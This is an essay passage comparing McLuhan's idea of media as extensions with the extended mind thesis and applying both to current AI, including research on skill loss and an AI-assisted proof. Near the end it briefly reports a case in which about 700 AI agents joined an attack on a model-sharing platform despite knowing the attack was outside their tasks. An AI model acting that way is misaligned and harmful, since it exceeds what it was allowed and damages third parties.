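Clark and Chalmers were unsure about the last condition, since people may acquire some beliefs without endorsing them. They expected the Internet to fail several of the conditions for most users. The media McLuhan had in mind fit the conditions less well. For example, a television viewer in 1964 didn't consult the set before acting and couldn't retrieve an earlier news item. A list of addresses on a phone comes much closer to meeting them.

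The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that even a close connection to a mind does not make a thing part of it. A pacemaker keeps blood flowing to the brain, and its owner's thinking might stop without it, but nobody thinks the pacemaker is part of the thinking. Clark replies that connection alone was never supposed to be enough. He counts the notebook as part of Otto's mind because its entries guide Otto's actions as memories would, whereas a pacemaker stores nothing for its owner to act on. Critics dispute how closely the notebook resembles memory. People remember the last items on a list better than the middle ones, for example, and a notebook shows no such effect. Whether this difference matters depends on how finely one describes memory, and there may be no neutral way to decide that.

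Clark's answer doesn't help McLuhan much, because it relies on what the information does for a particular person, whereas McLuhan relied on the connection. Even if Otto's paper notebook is part of his mind, it isn't part of his nervous system. Clark and Chalmers also thought it "far from plausible" that consciousness extended outside the head in their examples. The extended mind thesis therefore supports neither McLuhan's claim about the nervous system nor his prediction about consciousness.

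It also suggests a different explanation of why people stop noticing their tools. Brey describes how a blind man learning to use a cane gradually stops attending to the cane and perceives the things around him through it. He stops noticing the cane because he has become good at using it, and he feels more of the street than he did before. McLuhan would have taken his inattention for numbness.

### One mind or everyone's?

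The physicist Robert Logan (2013), in *McLuhan Extended and the Extended Mind Thesis (EMT)*, argues that McLuhan foreshadowed Clark and Chalmers. Logan worked with McLuhan for seven years and gave a paper called "The Extended Mind" in 1997, the year before theirs appeared. After hearing Clark lecture in Toronto in 2004, Logan wrote to him about the similarities. Clark had written about technological environments that "we create these supportive environments, but they create us too", which reminded Logan of a saying McLuhan often used, that we shape our tools and then they shape us. Logan notes that John Culkin put it into words first. Clark replied that other people had pointed out the parallels. He said he had never read McLuhan but had perhaps "been indirectly influenced by these ideas through many filtered pathways".

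Logan is right about the theme, since both men thought that people are unusually ready to build tools into themselves and that the tools change them in return. But the resemblance is mostly in their conclusions. McLuhan had no equivalent of the comparison between Otto and Inga, and he set no conditions that a medium had to meet to count as an extension.

Logan also acknowledges a large difference, and he thinks McLuhan went further. Clark and Chalmers ask where one person's mind ends, while McLuhan claimed that electricity joins everyone's minds into one. Clark and Chalmers accept that other people can be part of someone's mind. In a very interdependent couple, one partner might serve as the other's notebook, and a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. But these relationships require considerable trust, and each belief still belongs to a particular person.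 The customer doesn't share the waiter's experiences. More relationships like these would produce many overlapping minds, not a single large one.

In McLuhan's version, it is unclear whose nervous system the network would extend. If it extends each person's, there are as many extensions as people, and those people use the same wires for different purposes. The dispatches that informed readers of *The Times* about the Crimea, for example, also embarrassed the generals. If it extends society's nervous system, society must already have had one. Brey accepts that a group can share an extension, as a family shares the warmth of a house, but he doubts that an organization can have any, because it has no body.

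### How fast is the global network?

McLuhan's comparison is stronger on speed. In 1850 Helmholtz measured nerve signals in frogs at roughly 30 metres a second, and the usual textbook figure for the fast fibres that control human muscles is about 100. At that speed, a signal travels two metres, the height of a tall person, in 20 milliseconds. Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum but only about 200,000 in an optical fibre, because the glass has a refractive index of about 1.5. A signal in the fibre therefore takes about 100 milliseconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, halfway round the Earth.

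A signal therefore takes only about five times as long to cross the planet as to cross the body, over a distance ten million times as great. Real cables take longer routes, and the equipment along them adds delays. But the nerve fibres that carry a dull ache transmit at only about a metre a second, so a message from the other side of the world can arrive sooner than the ache from a stubbed toe. McLuhan's claim fits optical fibre better than it fits the early telegraph. In 1858, Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to the American president took about sixteen hours to get through the first Atlantic cable.

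But fast signals alone don't produce unified experience. Sound takes about nine milliseconds to travel between two people sitting three metres apart, less time than a nerve signal needs to get from foot to head, yet their experiences remain separate however long they talk.

### Do media come from the body at all?

The German media theorist Friedrich Kittler (1943–2011) rejected the idea of extension altogether. In a statement quoted on the European Graduate School's *Friedrich Kittler* page, he said media are not "pseudopods for extending the human body" (pseudopods are the temporary limbs of an amoeba) but follow a "logic of escalation" that leaves people behind. He thought new media develop in response to older ones, usually in war. In *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* (1986), he linked sound recording and film to the American Civil War, radio and television to the First World War, and the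 computer to the Second.

The history of codebreaking is a good example of technologies developing in response to other technologies rather than to overstrained ears or nerves. Britain cut Germany's undersea cables in August 1914, which made Germany more dependent on radio. Anyone could listen to radio, so armies came to rely on cipher machines. During the Second World War, British engineers built Colossus, an early electronic computer, to help break the messages from one of these machines.

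Where a machine comes from is a separate question from what it does. Colossus existed because of a cipher machine, but it did the kind of comparing and counting that people could do by hand, only far faster. Brey's account allows for this, since he says that new artifacts build on people's existing extensions as well as their bodies. Logan finds a similar idea in McLuhan, who expected one technology to lead to another. Kittler does weaken the case for autoamputation as an explanation of invention. His claim that media leave people behind is less convincing, at least for Colossus, which printed counts that the codebreakers had to interpret.

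## Did McLuhan anticipate today's AI?

McLuhan hardly ever used the term "artificial intelligence". In *The Fourth Brain*, Kuhns (2024) reports finding it only once in all of McLuhan's work, in a 1978 speech draft that names the laboratory where the computer scientist Marvin Minsky worked. Any claim that McLuhan foresaw today's AI therefore rests on what he said about computers or media in general.

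### The case that he did

Kuhns is McLuhan's most enthusiastic defender. He suggests that McLuhan might have seen ChatGPT as the beginning of a "fourth brain", added to the three layers into which the neuroscientist Paul MacLean divided the human brain. His best evidence is a 1967 magazine article that McLuhan wrote with George Leonard, two years before engineers connected the first computers of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. They predicted that a worldwide network of computers would give students all of mankind's factual knowledge "in a matter of minutes or seconds". But the article describes looking things up, which a search engine can do, and a year earlier McLuhan had said that the computer's real job had nothing to do with retrieval.

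Both remarks also appear in the earlier collection in which Kuhns arranged McLuhan's sayings under headings about AI. He drew the sayings from a database of more than 8,000 passages, and acknowledges that word searches make it possible to do the same for "any idea whatsoever". The weakness of this method is that someone who knows how AI turned out can pick the passages that fit and ignore the others. For example, under a heading about aligning AI with human goals, Kuhns places a line from a 1966 letter in which McLuhan hoped that people could enlist technologies "on the side of traditional values". McLuhan was writing about technologies in general, and the line doesn't mention a machine that might pursue the wrong goal. Kuhns also says he has never seen McLuhan treat the computer as a potential threat to humanity, although his own collection includes the 1962 warning about an electronic brain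 and "panic terrors".

Other writers apply McLuhan's theory to AI instead of collecting his predictions. Barrientos-Báez, Barceló-Sánchez and Caldevilla-Domínguez (2026), in *Updating McLuhan*, call generative AI a "radical cognitive extension" because it takes over writing, summarising and coming up with ideas. They expect a technology for increasing intelligence to end in dependence and "cognitive atrophy", following McLuhan's later rule that any technology pushed far enough reverses into the opposite of what it was for. Kushner, in *Consciousness à la Marshall McLuhan* (2026), also treats AI as a new environment that shapes how people think, but expects its influence to be mostly "salubrious", with better access to information and more creativity.

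These two papers, published within months of each other, draw nearly opposite conclusions from the same theory. McLuhan's theory implies that AI will change people profoundly, but we can't tell from it whether the change will be good. The rule about reversal doesn't help, because it can't be used to predict how much use is too much.

### A medium that makes suggestions

Cheriti, in the literature review *McLuhan Today* (2025), argues that McLuhan underestimated media with "agency-like qualities". Cheriti describes AI as both a channel and an actor because a chatbot composes its own replies, whereas television carried programmes that people had made. McLuhan never thought that media were neutral channels, but he thought they affected people by surrounding them, much as a climate does. That account doesn't cover a chatbot working out what each person wants to hear.

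Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "midtended" for cognition that lies between what a person intends and what an external tool contributes. In the paper's example, a speaker at a conference can't find the word to describe the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it as exactly what they meant. Generative AI can make such suggestions continually while a person writes or draws. The suggestions help form the person's intention, though the person still feels like the author. The paper compares this to pottery, in which a potter discovers the shape of a pot partly by working the clay. With generative AI, the clay has also begun to shape itself in anticipation of the potter's movements.

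McLuhan's idea of the servomechanism covers half of this, since he held that people adjust to their tools. But a tool such as a canoe doesn't learn the paddler's habits and propose a route. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo don't claim that all use of AI is like this. They class ordinary questions and answers with a chatbot as conversation.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, doubt that a language model is an extension when people use it well. One of Clark and Chalmers's conditions was that Otto automatically accepts what his notebook tells him. Language models can be confidently wrong, so a sensible user checks their output, and Margondai and colleagues conclude that such a model is "consulted, not extended". They also report that automatic acceptance is the main way teams of people and AI go wrong. It follows that careless users come closer to having an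 extended mind than careful ones do. McLuhan set no such condition and might have welcomed this result, because he thought people were most attached to their extensions when they had stopped paying attention to them.

Guest (2026), in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, defines AI as any relationship in which a device appears to do some of a person's mental work, so even an abacus can qualify. The relationship can enhance the person's abilities, replace the work without affecting those abilities, or displace them. Her example in a 2025 preprint of the paper is the calculator. Adults who already know arithmetic lose nothing by using one, but a child who hasn't learned to add can use it to avoid learning. This gives some support to David Sarnoff's view of technology, which McLuhan had mocked, because the effect of the same calculator depends on who uses it and how. However, she thinks chatbot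 users typically contribute only a prompt and so have little chance to learn anything.

### Translation and data gathering

McLuhan's prediction of instant translation has largely come true, at least for widely used languages. Languages with little written material are still harder for computers to translate. Unlike the Mark II machine, whose output McLuhan quoted in 1964, current language models relate each word to the others in the passage, so they usually select the right meaning of an ambiguous word.

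However, the way engineers got computers to translate well counts against McLuhan's next step, which was to bypass language altogether. As Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo explain, a language model learns by repeatedly guessing the next word in existing texts and adjusting itself to reduce its errors. Computers became good translators by training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Better translation also hasn't brought the "universal understanding and unity" that McLuhan hoped for, which is not very surprising, since people who share a language also fight wars.

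His remark about computers recording every stick of chewing gum has aged better than any of his other statements about them. Shops, phones and websites now record small purchases and movements, and companies use the records to predict what people will do next. Kuhns says that in McLuhan's day the remark could have been a comedian's joke. But the American journalist Vance Packard raised the same worry in *The Naked Society*, a popular book about surveillance and personal files published in the same year as *Understanding Media*.

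McLuhan's explanation, that people had put their nervous systems outside their bodies, is less convincing today. Barrientos-Báez and colleagues prefer the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff's account of "surveillance capitalism", in which companies collect data about behaviour because they can profit from predicting it. The profit motive explains why they want some data more than others. McLuhan came closer to Zuboff's account when he complained that people had leased their eyes and ears to private companies.

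### Numbness and lost skill

Several recent experiments have tested whether people do worse without AI after they have used it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave 354 Americans fifteen fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant for the first twelve and then lost it without warning. This group solved 57 per cent of the last three problems on average, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked alone throughout.

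That comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers had excluded anyone who got fewer than three of the first twelve problems right. This removed weak participants from the control group but kept weak participants in the AI group who had copied correct answers. The researchers then ran a second experiment with 667 people, which began with a test of basic ability. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 per cent of the problems and the control group 77 per cent. Most of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the harm.

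Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no such loss. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to read an email from an imaginary boss, study some information about a business problem and write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant for this task, and everyone then answered further questions without it. People who had used the AI did no worse on these questions than those who hadn't. Among less-educated participants, they did slightly better, by 0.171 standard deviations, which is enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Within the AI group, those who had relied heavily on the assistant did much better on the later questions only if they had also kept working hard at the task themselves.

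The two results may be compatible. Liu and colleagues set new problems, whereas Cruces and colleagues asked about the same business problem, so the AI may just have helped people understand that case. Motivation may matter too, because the Argentine participants could earn more by answering well, but Liu and colleagues told theirs that pay didn't depend on correct answers. Some of those who lost the AI may have been less willing to try rather than less able to do fractions.

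Both experiments were also short. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that results like those of Liu and colleagues don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. Margondai and colleagues discuss a longer study of experienced colonoscopy doctors. After their clinics introduced AI, the rate at which they found growths without its help fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. But the study covered only nineteen doctors, and critics pointed out that the patients seen before and after the change were different.

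McLuhan's numb person doesn't notice what a technology is doing to them, however skilfully they use it. Even a lasting loss of skill, such as no longer being able to add fractions, would not be numbness in this sense. The participants in Liu and colleagues' second experiment seem to have known how they had used the AI. Of the 37 who said they hadn't used it, 84 per cent had never sent it a message. Asking people whether they had noticed any change in their own performance would be a better test of McLuhan's claim.

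Some evidence suggests that people are not generally numb to AI. Margondai and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. If adopting a medium numbed people to it, concern should not have grown as AI spread. McLuhan could reply that people worry about what AI produces, such as fake pictures, and overlook what it does to their minds, but it is now common to fear that AI will make people think less, which is a fear about the medium itself.

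### Shared awareness without language

A general consciousness that would bypass language is now the least supported of McLuhan's predictions about computers. Chatbots depend on words even more than television did. Experimental brain implants, which might seem closer to what he imagined, mostly help paralysed people move a cursor or produce words. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo consider a direct connection between generative AI and the brain still well out of the public's reach.

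Barrientos-Báez and colleagues think that AI is moving society in the opposite direction. In their view, systems that choose material for each user divide people into small, hostile groups with little common ground, and McLuhan's global village is becoming a "global panopticon", after the design for a prison in which a guard could watch every inmate. This is an interpretation based on other theorists' work, and they offer no measurements of their own. Still, it points to a problem with McLuhan's assumption that faster connections would give people more of the same experience, since computers can also show each person something different. Even if millions of people consult the same chatbot, sharing a source of information does not give them a shared consciousness.

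### The computer as a dummy

McLuhan thought that even a conscious computer would extend human consciousness, as a dummy extends a ventriloquist. Nobody has established that any existing AI is conscious, so the situation he described may not have arisen. But a dummy says only what the ventriloquist has thought of, so his comparison also implies that people control what a computer says, which is no longer a good description of AI.

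In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the general approach but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of computer code. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four computer checks, which found no errors.

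People took longer to understand the proof. Alpöge released it before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Two days later, Rubinstein's guide for human readers, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages but still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove. McLuhan's comparison with a ventriloquist fits this case poorly, because a ventriloquist already knows what the dummy's words mean. His comparison with a telescope fits no better, since an astronomer sees what the telescope shows, whereas mathematicians knew that this proof was correct before they could follow it. But the proof does support his 1966 remark that the computer's real job would be discovery.

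Alpöge at least wanted the result that Claude produced. By contrast, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, despite recognising that this was outside their assigned tasks. Kuhns wonders whether McLuhan half expected something like this, because in some stories the dummy turns on its owner, but McLuhan used the dummy to make the opposite point.

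The best defence of McLuhan is that people build these systems from human language and for human purposes. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare AI to road signs, which serve the purposes of the people who put them up without understanding anything. An AI trained on traffic data could design new signs, but their purpose would still come from people. Guest goes further and argues that AI "is humans" in disguise, because it depends on human work that users don't see. Claude's proof likewise drew on generations of human mathematics, and Alpöge had chosen the problem.

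This defence explains why people can use and often understand what AI systems produce. It doesn't explain how a system made from human writing can find a proof no human had found, or why it sometimes does things its makers don't want. Comparing AI to a child rather than a dummy allows for both.

In 1950, fourteen years before *Understanding Media*, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He expected that its teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the machine.
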